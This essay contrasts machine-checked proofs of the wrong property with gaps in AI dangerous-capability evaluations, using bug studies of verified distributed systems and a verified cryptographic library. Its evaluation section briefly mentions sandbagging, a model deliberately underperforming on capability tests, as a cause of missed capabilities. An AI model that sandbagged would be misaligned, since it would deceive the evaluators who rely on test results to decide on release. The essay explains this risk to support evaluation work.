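# When a Valid Proof Covers the Wrong Property: False Assurance from Formal Verification Compared with Blind Spots in AI Capability Evaluations

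## What a proof shows and what a test shows

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program behaves as a description written in a formal language requires. A tool called a verifier or prover checks the proof mechanically. Researchers have applied the method to an operating system kernel, a C compiler, distributed systems and a cryptographic library (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, *DafnyCert*, 2026). In capability evaluation, a younger practice, AI developers and outside testers give a model tasks to find out whether it could, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. The results inform decisions about releasing the model.

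People rely on proofs and evaluations they cannot check, and both can mislead them. A very small program is enough to show how a proof can do this.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose someone needs a routine that sorts a list of numbers. That need is the *requirement*, which is what people need the system to do or never do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specification* is the formal statement, including its assumptions, that the prover checks a proof against. In this example, the specification has a single condition, that the output is in ascending order.

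Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this condition. Ascending order means that no item is larger than a later one, and an empty list has no items to compare, so the condition holds for every input. The proof is valid, but the prover works only from the program and the specification, so it does not check the program against the English request for a sorted list.

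Requiring the output to also be a permutation of the input, meaning the same items, including repeats, in any order, fixes the specification. *Sort*, a chapter of Princeton University's teaching material for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), requires both this and ascending order. Returning an empty list then violates the specification whenever the input is nonempty.

Specifications usually have two parts. A *precondition* is what must be true of the input before the program runs, and a *postcondition* is what must be true of the result. HASLab's *Why3 Verification of Functional Programs* gives the example of insertion sort's helper routine, which inserts one new number into a list. The precondition is that the list is already in order. The postconditions are that the result is in order and that it contains the old items plus the new one.

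The verification tool uses the code and these conditions to generate *proof obligations*, logical statements that must all be true for the code to meet its specification, and passes them to an automatic solver. One obligation covers the case where the new number is no larger than the first item, so the code puts it at the front. The solver needs the precondition to prove that the longer list is still in order. Without it, the statement is false, because inserting 4 into the list 5, 1 returns 4, 5, 1.

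Once the solver has proved every obligation, the postcondition holds for every input that satisfies the precondition, including inputs nobody thought to test. The proof does not cover inputs that violate the precondition. If the solver cannot prove an obligation, the tool reports which one, often with a counterexample, as Philipp (2026) describes in *The Prover Is the Judge*.

### Strong, weak, vacuous and infeasible specifications

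Silva and colleagues define four kinds of specification, and the definitions make no reference to what anybody wanted. Write P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition. An input x is allowed if it satisfies P, and A(x) is the set of outputs that Q permits on it:

A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) holds }

| Kind | Condition | A sorting specification of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | At least one input is allowed, and A(x) has exactly one member for every allowed x | Output ascending, and a permutation of the input |
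| Weak | A(x) has more than one member for some allowed x | Output ascending |
| Vacuous | No x satisfies P | Precondition: the list has more than 100 items and fewer than 10 |
| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some allowed x | Output a permutation of the input, each item strictly larger than the one before |

If the specification requires only ascending order, the set A(x) of accepted outputs for the input 3, 1, 2 contains the list 1, 2, 3, but also the empty list, the list 7, and infinitely many others. A weak specification therefore accepts two programs that give different outputs on the same allowed input. Adding the permutation clause leaves only one output in the set. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction. Two ascending permutations of the same list must both begin with its smallest item, and the same argument applies to the rest of the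 list.

Infeasible specifications do little damage in practice. For example, if a specification requires a program to return a strictly ascending permutation of any list, no program can meet it for a list that contains the number 2 twice. A verifier that also checks termination will therefore reject every program, which alerts the specification's author to the problem. A vacuous specification is worse because every program meets it. *FCP* (2026), which studied machine-written specifications for four hardware designs, proved two of the properties vacuous. Silva and colleagues check for this problem by having the verifier try to prove a false statement from the preconditions. A successful proof means the preconditions contradict each other, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out a contradiction because the solver is incomplete.

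A specification can be strong enough to allow only one output for each input and still be wrong. Amster and colleagues show a routine that should remove the first element of an array, but its specification requires the result to be exactly the original array without its *last* element.

A weak specification is not always a mistake. UT Austin's *specifications for a sorting program* covers sorting records by a key, such as people by surname, and lets two records with the same key come out in either order. This is correct if nobody cares about the order of two people called Smith. Silva and colleagues therefore count weakness as a failure to capture the task only when the task has a single intended behaviour. Weak specifications were common in the benchmark programs they examined.

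The defect is called a *mis-specified property*, meaning a specification that is wrong or leaves out part of the requirement. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to specify pairs of numbers with no common factor other than 1. The model required only that the two numbers not both be even, which accepts 3 and 6 even though both are divisible by 3. A specification can also be too strict. Another model in the same work wrote one so convoluted that it rejected correct solutions, but that kind of error tends to show up when someone tries to prove that correct code meets the specification.

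### Checking the specification itself

Engineers have separate words for the two jobs. *Verification* asks whether the system meets its specification, *validation* whether the specification is the right one. Teaching slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, reduce the matter to a pair of questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" NASA draws the same line in its systems engineering guidance. Verification there means showing compliance with each written "shall" statement, and validation means showing that the product does its job in the intended environment, for typical users, under realistic conditions. (NASA calls the "shall" statements requirements. Since they are written down and approved, they sit closer to a specification in the sense above.)

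A proof can only verify a program against its specification. The Princeton chapter states that nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, because it starts as an informal requirement in someone's mind. The chapter suggests building confidence by stating the specification twice, in different terms, and proving the two versions equivalent, as its exercises do for two definitions of ascending order. This catches slips in either definition, but it would not have caught the missing permutation clause, because the empty list satisfies both definitions.

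Amster and colleagues instead have one AI model translate the specification back into plain English without access to the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. This method finds many mismatches, but it also misses some and raises false alarms. Its result is therefore a fallible judgement about meaning and does not have the certainty of the proof.

### What a proof takes for granted

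A proof about software is a proof about a mathematical model of the software. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives the same short factorial function in Haskell and OCaml, identical except for one symbol of syntax. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell version returns 265252859812191058636308480000000 and the OCaml version returns 458793068007522304. OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap round when a number gets too large, so a proof that treats integers as unbounded would be correct about the Haskell program but not about the OCaml one.

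A proof's *trusted computing base* is everything the proof assumes to be correct: the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime, and the hardware. Philipp puts the specification first in such a list and names a correct proof of a wrong specification as the risk that remains after everything else. Security engineers often use the term more narrowly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the seL4 kernel, uses it to mean the amount of code that must be verified for a given security property to hold.

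seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a good example of the list in full. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and among the most thoroughly verified pieces of software in existence. Its proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors are correct, that some 1,200 lines of start-up code have done their work, and that the hardware behaves as the model predicts. They assume that no other device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. On some processors the compiler has dropped off the list, because the team checks its output as well. An error in the proof checker is possible too, but the page advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first. The makers of seL4 add that users may have expectations of the kernel which the proved properties do not capture.

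The start-up code lies outside the *verification boundary*, the line between code that checked proofs cover and code that people trust without them. A program described as "verified" can fail for quite different reasons. If a sorting program fails, the proof may be valid but the specification may fall short of the requirement, as with the empty list. Another possibility is that nobody has checked the proof. Proof tools generally let users accept an obligation without proving it. In Coq, users do this by writing `Admitted`, which the Princeton exercises put wherever the student has yet to supply a proof. An obligation accepted this way is an *admitted proof*, and a program that rests on one has no proof of that part. The fault may also be in the code that reads the list from a file, which no proof ever covered. Only the empty list is a case of proving the wrong property, so only cases like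 it are evidence about how dangerous that is.

### What a test result establishes

A software test runs the real program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the tester expects. One test is enough to expose the empty-list program, because it returns an empty list when given 3, 1, 2. The expected answer captures the requirement for that input, so nobody has to formalise it. But if a routine fails only on lists of more than a million items, every test on short lists will pass. Bernardi and colleagues mention a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing all missed. This is a strong argument for proof because, when the specification is right, a proof covers all the inputs that testers would never reach.

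A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects, including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. Evaluators choose tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and score the model's attempts at them.

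A model's performance depends heavily on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, attempts and training that evaluators use to bring out its full ability. A model that fails on a bare question may succeed with a better prompt, a command line and twenty tries. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration. Developers know this, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to use prompt engineering, further training and software tools to avoid underestimating its models. The reviewers gave the company half marks because it had not shown that its effort would match that of a determined attacker.

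A success on such a test is stronger evidence than a failure. A model is capable of a task if there is some way to get it to do the task, so one genuine success is enough to establish the capability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Showing that a model is incapable would require ruling out every way of getting it to do the task, including prompts nobody has written and tools nobody has built. Repeated failures show only that the attempts made so far did not find the capability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound, because there is no principled method for telling whether elicitation has been as good as it could be.

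A test gives a *false negative* when it misses a fault or capability that is present. In capability evaluations, one cause is poor elicitation. Another is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, a problem that doesn't arise in ordinary software testing.

Failures to elicit harmful output can still be informative about a narrower question, which is how often a model produces it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the test's results would differ between a model with an elevated rate of harm and one with an acceptable rate. Kaur shows that if the elevated rate would make harm common, a test that finds none can be strong evidence that the rate is acceptable. The same result is almost no evidence about whether the model could produce a rare harmful output under any elicitation,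 however many prompts were tried. Barnett and Thiergart do give failures some weight when the concern is misuse. If evaluators are better at eliciting a capability than any likely attacker, because they can retrain the model or work with a version that has no safety training, their failure is some evidence about what attackers could achieve. It is much weaker evidence about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to elicit.

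### The claim at issue

Readers of a report of failed attempts can object that someone should try harder. A proof seems to leave no room for that objection, because it covers every allowed input and a machine has checked it. Trying harder will never overturn the proof, however far the specification is from the requirement. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, argue that many non-experts who hear that a system has been "proved secure" think it is safe from all possible attacks, while specialists mean that it is safe from an attacker with the powers written into the model. They compare the lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. They note that fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes, also gives conditional assurance, yet few people describe it as a guarantee.

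*Unwarranted confidence* here means how much safer people believe a system is than the evidence justifies. The claim to examine is that a valid proof of the wrong property can produce more unwarranted confidence than an imperfect test does.

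## Sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in unverified code or in what that code relied on, three were in verification tools, and two were in specifications. Only the two specification bugs are clear cases of proving the wrong property, and the developers disputed that one of them was a bug.

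A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages over a network. Large databases work this way so that they keep running when one machine fails. Such systems are hard to get right because any machine can crash at any moment and the network can lose, delay, repeat or reorder messages. There are far too many combinations of these events to test, so distributed systems are an obvious target for proof.

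### What each system proved

IronFleet came from Microsoft Research. The study concentrated on its library, which uses the MultiPaxos protocol to keep copies of a program in sync across several machines. The developers proved the library *linearizable*, which means roughly that clients cannot tell the group of machines from a single machine handling one request at a time. They also proved that a client that keeps sending a request eventually gets a reply, provided enough machines keep working and the network eventually delivers messages promptly.

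Verdi, from the University of Washington, has a proof of linearizability for a different protocol, Raft. It also saves its data to disk and recovers it after a crash. Chapar, from MIT, is a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name. Its developers proved a weaker guarantee called *causal consistency*, under which anyone who can see an event's effect can also see its cause. They also ran a model checker on programs that use the store. A model checker searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule.

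To send a packet or write a file, verified code must call a *shim layer*, which is ordinary unverified code that connects it to the operating system. The proof assumes that this layer behaves in a particular way.

### The search and the counts

Fonseca and colleagues read the code, the specifications and the documentation, listed the assumptions they could find, and guessed where something might be missing. They checked the guesses with debuggers, test programs and a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols.

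| System | Main guarantee | Shim-layer bugs | Tool bugs | Specification bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Linearizability, eventual reply | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Verdi | Linearizability | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Causal consistency | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols themselves. The practical damage came from the shim layers, where nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. Verdi, the only one of the three systems that wrote to disk, had the most. (Xi Wang, one of the study's four authors, also helped build Verdi.) Neither specification bug made a server misbehave, but each could have let a faulty program pass verification.

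### A counter that may count twice

The study labels IronFleet's specification bug I1. Suppose a client uses the library to run a counter that stands at 5, and asks the servers to add one. The servers raise the counter to 6, but the network loses the reply. The client cannot tell a lost reply from a lost request, so it sends the request again. To stop the second copy from raising the counter to 7, systems usually number each client's requests. If a number repeats, the servers return the earlier answer instead of running the request again. Programmers call this guarantee *exactly-once semantics*.

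IronFleet's code removed duplicates in this way, but its specification did not require it to. Its developers, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, describe the specification in *IronFleet* (2015) as "simply linearizability", which means the library must produce the same outputs as one machine running the application's requests in sequence. The 85-line formal version does not limit how often a single request may appear in that sequence. A machine that ran "add one" twice would therefore satisfy it, and 7 would be an acceptable answer.

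Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated this by changing seven lines of the program to disable duplicate removal, and the altered program still passed verification. They also combined the library's specification with that of a counter application and proved, with a machine-checked lemma, that a single operation could leave the counter in any state. The lemma depends only on the specifications, so it holds however the code is written.

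The gap is more awkward because IronFleet's other theorem guarantees a reply to a client that *keeps resending* its request. A program could eventually answer every such client, run some of the requests several times, and still meet both parts of the specification.

The developers confirmed that the specification lacked the guarantee and said they had known this. In their view, linearizability does not include exactly-once semantics, and the application using the library could remove duplicates itself. The IronFleet paper is consistent with that account, since it mentions a cache of replies as a way "to avoid unnecessary work", which suggests an optimisation. The developers did prove exactly-once delivery of messages between servers for a separate key-value store in the same project, so they knew how to state such a property.

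Other experts define linearizability differently. In *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, a paper from the same conference as IronFleet's, Lee, Park and colleagues (2015) call an operation linearizable only if it appears to happen instantaneously and exactly once. Their example shows that even a plain write is unsafe to repeat. Client B writes the value 2, and the server crashes before confirming it. Client A then writes 3. Client B, having received no confirmation, sends its write again, and the value goes back to 2, so A has seen B's single write take effect twice.

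Both sides accept the theorem, so no proof can settle their disagreement over who should remove duplicates. The developers left that to whoever writes the application, which is reasonable if that person knows about it. Fonseca and colleagues call the omission a bug because applications generally expect such a library to remove duplicates itself. The people who build on the library have at least as good a claim as the specification's author to decide whether the specification is complete, since they get the wrong answer. If only the author could decide, no intentional omission could make a specification incomplete.

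A short specification is supposed to protect those people because, as Hawblitzel and colleagues argue, a sceptic can read a simple one and understand the system's properties. That did not work very well here. Fonseca and colleagues were reading the specification in search of faults, and they wrote that the missing guarantee was not obvious to them at first. In their conference slides, they proposed either deleting duplicate removal from the code or adding it to the specification and proving it. The developers did neither and instead added a comment to the source code saying that the specification does not cover exactly-once semantics. The theorem is unchanged, but programmers who read the comment will no longer expect that guarantee from it.

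MIT's lecture notes on the study, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, mention a similar mismatch in FSCQ, a verified file system. FSCQ's specification for the command that forces a file's data onto the disk did not match what some users expected. The notes suggest verifying an application on top of the library. Anyone who tried to prove a key-value store correct using IronFleet's specification would probably get stuck at the missing guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues also recommend this approach, but point out that the application has its own specification, which might also be wrong.

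### An assertion that cannot fail

The other specification bug, C4, was a mistake that nobody defended. In one of Chapar's example programs, a client stores a photo and then a post with the text "Uploaded". A second client fetches the post and, if the text is "Uploaded", fetches the photo. Causal consistency guarantees that the photo will be there, and an assertion in the program was supposed to check this.

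The assertion tested the post instead of the photo. It was also inside a branch that runs only when the post's text is "Uploaded", so the post could not be empty at that point and the check passed whatever had happened to the photo. Changing one variable name fixed it, and the developers agreed to make the change. Chapar's developers had written the condition correctly in the paper that introduced the system but made the mistake in the code.

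### A packet that arrives twice

Chapar's servers send updates to each other using UDP, a basic network protocol that can lose or repeat packets. Bug C1 follows from that choice. Fonseca and colleagues triggered it with three clients on three servers:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`.
2. Client A replaces it with "Request".
3. Client B reads `key` and gets "Request".
4. Client B stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
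5. The network delivers a second copy of the update from step 1 to Client C's server.
6. Client C reads `key-effect` and gets "Reply".
7. Client C reads `key` and gets "NA".

Client C can see the reply but not the request that prompted it, which causal consistency rules out. Before applying an update, a Chapar server checks that every update it depends on has already arrived. The repeated update from step 1 passes this check because anything it depended on had already arrived, so it overwrites the newer value.

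The proof was valid for a network that never repeats a packet. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency does hold whenever the communication properties in their formal model hold. They suggested either making the real network behave like the model, by dropping UDP or adding acknowledgements, or making the model more realistic by including reordered packets. Fonseca and colleagues count C1 as a shim-layer bug because the shim did not provide the guarantees that the verified code relied on. But a specification includes its assumptions, so C1 could reasonably also count as a specification error, and the split of 11, three and two depends partly on how such bugs are classified.

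Most of the other shim-layer bugs are easier to classify. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not escape them, so a client could inject several commands in one request. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between would lose the data.

One Verdi crash came from code that Coq generated from a verified source. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The function computed the right list, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

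### Success messages from a prover that had crashed

In each of the three tool bugs, a proof was never checked. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran the Dafny verifier on each file and searched its output for errors. If Dafny's underlying prover, Z3, crashed, Dafny still printed its usual error count, which did not include crashes, and then a second line reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the first line, marked the file as passed, and built the program. When Z3 crashed, NuBuild therefore accepted any program, including one that asserted `false`.

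The researchers found NuBuild's bug because of another one. IronFleet's distribution paired a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. That fault alone would only have prevented verification, but NuBuild reported every failure as a success. A developer would have had little reason to suspect a problem, since no warning appeared and the build took about as long as usual. NuBuild could also spread its work over many machines, so verification could occasionally have failed silently when a single machine ran short of memory.

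In the third bug, a user who interrupted verification on Linux or macOS got a report that the files had verified, although in this case the tool did not go on to build the program. All three faults were in the machinery around the prover, and the study found none in the parts that do the logical reasoning. (It did not set out to look there.)

### Breaking the program on purpose

Fonseca and colleagues generalized their seven-line change to IronFleet into a method they call *negative testing*. A tool deliberately breaks part of the program and reruns the verifier. If verification fails, the specification covers what the tool broke. If the program still verifies, the tool broke something that the specification does not require, and a person has to decide whether to add that requirement.

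Their tool altered parts of conditions, blocked updates to data, and commented out whole statements. Starting from three functions in IronFleet, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a version that passed verification but no longer removed duplicates. Developers have to tell the tool which functions to alter. Random changes are inefficient because IronFleet's behaviour is described at two levels that must agree, so the tool has to break both in matching ways. Silva and colleagues have since used altered programs of this kind to produce checkable certificates that a specification is weak.

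Negative testing became part of a toolkit called PK, short for Panacea Kit. PK also includes the fuzzer, test programs that exercise Verdi's shim layer without the verified code, and deliberately faulty proofs that a working verifier should reject. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, missing Chapar's useless assertion, the interrupted verifier, and the crash from exhausted stack memory. The researchers built PK after finding the bugs and designed it around them, so 13 of 16 is not an estimate of its success rate on other bugs. The result does show that fairly ordinary testing can detect most of these bugs, which the proofs did not rule out.

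### What the proofs prevented

To see what verification might have prevented, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of confirmed bug reports for four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They excluded minor bugs and those that did not affect correct functioning. Of the remaining 555, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. Their explanation is that a verified component can break a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second fault, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

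Protocol bugs were only about 2% of the sample, though. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160, and the three prototypes had few comparable features. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals because the unverified systems were larger and had far more users, and because they took those systems' bugs from reports but searched for the prototypes' bugs by hand. They also acknowledge that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small basis for general conclusions, and that they don't know how many bugs they missed.

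Jones (2017) objected on a system-safety mailing list that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques: "Given X resources, which technique produces the most reliable software?" The objection is fair. Fonseca and colleagues show that verified protocols held up under a long search for bugs, but not that proof was the way to reach that reliability with the fewest resources.

Unverified software still has protocol-level bugs. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes six severe bugs in ZooKeeper 3.9.1, which had consequences including lost and inconsistent data. Each took tens of steps to appear. The researchers found all six by model checking, but they could find five of them only after writing a more detailed specification than the existing one. In *Specula* (2026), an automated search of 48 concurrent and distributed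 systems found 249 bugs, 200 of them through model checking. The researchers reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68 of those by the time of the paper.

A formal model can also be wrong where the code is right. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that the developers of this Microsoft framework corrected safety violations present only in their specification, and that the code had bugs that checking the specification could not find. They made more progress by comparing records of the real system's behavior with what the specification allowed.

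### Ten more specification bugs

Two specification bugs are too few to show how common such errors are. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for more in six open-source systems verified with Dafny and found ten, with at least one in each system. Three were in QBFT, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on blocks in a blockchain. Two each were in the TrueSat logic solver and an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, and one each in a formal specification of Ethereum 2.0, a protocol for Ethereum validators, and the file server daisy-nfsd. The systems' developers confirmed all ten, although the daisy-nfsd developers already knew about theirs. Manos Kapritsos, a member of the *IronSpec* team, had helped build IronFleet. *IronSpec* counts IronFleet's missing guarantee as a specification bug but doesn't mention the dispute.

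Unlike negative testing, which changes the program, IronSpec's mutation tool makes the specification slightly stricter and checks whether the existing proof still goes through. If it does, the code does more than the original specification demanded, which may point to an omission. The tool produced 61 such hints across all the specifications tested, including some with planted bugs, and 13 of the hints concerned acceptable behaviour. A simpler tool looks for results that the specification leaves partly or wholly unconstrained, and found five of the ten bugs. When the researchers suspected a gap, they wrote small proofs that the specification allowed a particular wrong result.

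The encryption library had a gap of this sort, because its specification allowed the encryption routine to return a single zero byte for any message. The real routine appeared to be correct, as did the code behind the other four bugs that the simpler tool found. But as with IronFleet's missing guarantee, a programmer could have introduced a mistake in a later version without any warning from the verifier.

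The errors in QBFT hid one another. The protocol has to survive dishonest participants, so its specification describes what an attacker can do. Goldweber and colleagues found that this attacker was too weak in one respect, because it could copy other participants' signed approvals only from certain kinds of message. It was also too strong, because it could put honest participants' approvals into a proposed block without receiving them. A loose specification for creating new blocks allowed even an honest participant to send out a proposal that already carried a full set of approvals. The original safety proof was valid, but for an attacker unlike any the protocol would meet. When the researchers corrected only the limit on copying approvals, the proof failed, and they constructed a sequence of events that broke the property it was supposed to guarantee.

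Goldweber and colleagues also cite a flaw in software already in use. In January 2022, the cryptocurrency lending platform Notional Finance found that one of its contracts (the programs that handle users' money) allowed double spending, even though the contract had been verified. The proof had passed because part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and people who inspected the specification by hand had missed the problem.

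## A verified cryptographic library with errors in its specification

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar were research prototypes, but a dispute that began in 2026 concerned verified software that people were already using. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and four were in formal specifications or proofs. At least three of those four seem to be cases of proofs that nobody checked, although all four look like cases of proving the wrong property.

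### What Cryspen set out to prove

libcrux is written in the programming language Rust. Its newer parts include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces and checks digital signatures. Both are meant to resist attack by quantum computers, and US government standards (FIPS 203 and FIPS 204) define them. hpke-rs encrypts messages to the holder of a public key.

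For older algorithms, libcrux uses code from HACL*, a library by researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. HACL* contains 245,000 lines of verified source code, according to Cryspen's statement on the dispute, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). The library is written in F*, a language for both programs and proofs, and Firefox and Linux use code generated from it.

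Cryspen writes the newer algorithms directly in Rust, and a tool called hax translates them into F*. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) describes using hax to prove that the code never crashes and that its results match a specification in F*, which someone wrote by restating the standard as mathematical functions. People therefore translate the standard twice, once into Rust and once into F*, and the proof is supposed to show that the two translations agree.

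### Bugs outside the proofs

The bug with the clearest consequences involved byte order. A number too large for one byte is stored in several, and programs have to agree on which comes first. If one program stores 258 as the bytes 1 and 2, another that reads them in the opposite order gets 513. libcrux has separate versions of its ML-KEM code for different processors, and Kobeissi reports that a byte-order mismatch between versions caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. The ratchet is the part of the messaging app that keeps replacing encryption keys, so that a stolen key exposes few messages. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, the failures affected users on several operating systems until a fix arrived.

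When Signal announced the ratchet in October 2025, Bhargavan (2025) wrote in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that Cryspen had contributed to the formal analysis of both the ratchet's design and its implementation.

In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found another platform bug in libcrux, which generated different keys and signatures from the same seed on two kinds of computer. The fault was in substitute code for Arm processors that lack a particular instruction. GitLab's advisory lists incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures among the effects. Bhargavan, who wrote the substitute code, accepted the blame and explained that it never ran on the newer Arm machines used for testing.

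The hpke-rs library could reuse a nonce, a number that must be different for each message encrypted under the same key. Reusing one can reveal the messages or let an attacker forge new ones. The library stored its message counter in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter would return to zero and the nonces would repeat. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains that the library's check for this compared the counter with a limit near 2^96, which a 32-bit number can never reach. (Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's firm.) Few applications would send that many messages under one key, which may be why Cryspen rated the flaw as medium severity while Symbolic Software called it critical.

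Two more bugs were in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. The standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit is 131,072 − 78 = 130,994. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) shows that the code doubled the first term and used 262,066. The numbers being checked cannot exceed 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. The second bug was a length check that used the previous count instead of the current one. Both bugs were in modules whose proof obligations the build accepted without checking.

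### A constant in the wrong formula

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3328, wrapping around to 0 at 3329. To keep messages short, it compresses these numbers to d bits each and later expands them. It expands a compressed number y by multiplying it by 3329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number.

A program can round a division by adding half the divisor first and then discarding the remainder. Expansion divides by 2^d, so it should add 2^(d−1):

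correct result = ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

Compression divides by 3329 instead, so the constant there is 1664, half of 3329 rounded down. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* found that Cryspen's F* specification used 1664 in both places:

specified result = ⌊(3329·y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

When d is 1, the correct formula maps 0 to ⌊1/2⌋ = 0 and 1 to ⌊3330/2⌋ = 1665. The specification's formula mapped 0 to ⌊1664/2⌋ = 832 and 1 to ⌊4993/2⌋ = 2496.

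| d | y | Correct | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The error would matter a great deal in a program that followed the specification. ML-KEM uses the d = 1 case to encode each bit of the secret as 0 or 1665, which are about as far apart as possible on a circle of 3329 numbers. Encryption adds small random errors, and the receiver works out which of the two values is closer. The specification's values, 832 and 2496, leave almost no margin in one direction, because adding just 1 to either makes the receiver read the wrong bit.

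The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses (1, 4, 5 and 10). Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by saying they do so for all five. When d is 11, the constants differ by 640, which is less than the divisor of 2,048, so the results agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

Cryspen's Rust code used the correct formula, so this error never affected anyone's messages. The specification also left out a step in encryption. ML-KEM converts polynomials into another representation to multiply them faster, and has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The missing step was one of these conversions back. The Rust code included it, so this error never affected messages either. Both errors had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

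### Twelve bits in the space of one

The third error was in a proof. Part of the ML-KEM code unpacks 24 bytes into sixteen 12-bit numbers, each between 0 and 4095. Under one *lemma*, an intermediate statement that other proofs rely on, each of these numbers had to fit in a single bit and so be 0 or 1. The lemma is false, because unpacking 24 bytes whose bits are all 1 gives sixteen copies of 4095. Symbolic Software traces the mistake to copying the lemma for 1-bit numbers without changing the bound. A developer added the false lemma in March 2025, in a change meant to remove admitted proofs.

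The build settings kept F* from rejecting the lemma. Cryspen kept a list of modules whose proofs were slow to check, and by default the build had F* admit these modules, accepting obligations it would normally have sent to its solver. In this mode, the lemma's proof script also admitted everything it was supposed to prove. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on checking for the slow modules.

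Cryspen's public status table nevertheless had "yes" in all three columns for the unpacking module, including the column for correctness. A comment at the top of the module's source file gave its status as "Lax", the term for this reduced checking. The build also admitted the module that should have connected the running code to the decompression formula, and the table had "yes" in all three columns for that module too. The description of Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) package lists as verified both the generic code for the high-level algorithms and serialization, which covers packing and unpacking.

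Bhargavan, however, states that all the code must be re-verified before Cryspen merges any proposed change. The two accounts are compatible if re-verifying means running the build with its default settings, but then a successful run doesn't show that the build's admitted obligations hold. Unlike IronFleet's build tool, which treated a prover crash as a success, the libcrux tools worked as configured.

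### What a full check would have found

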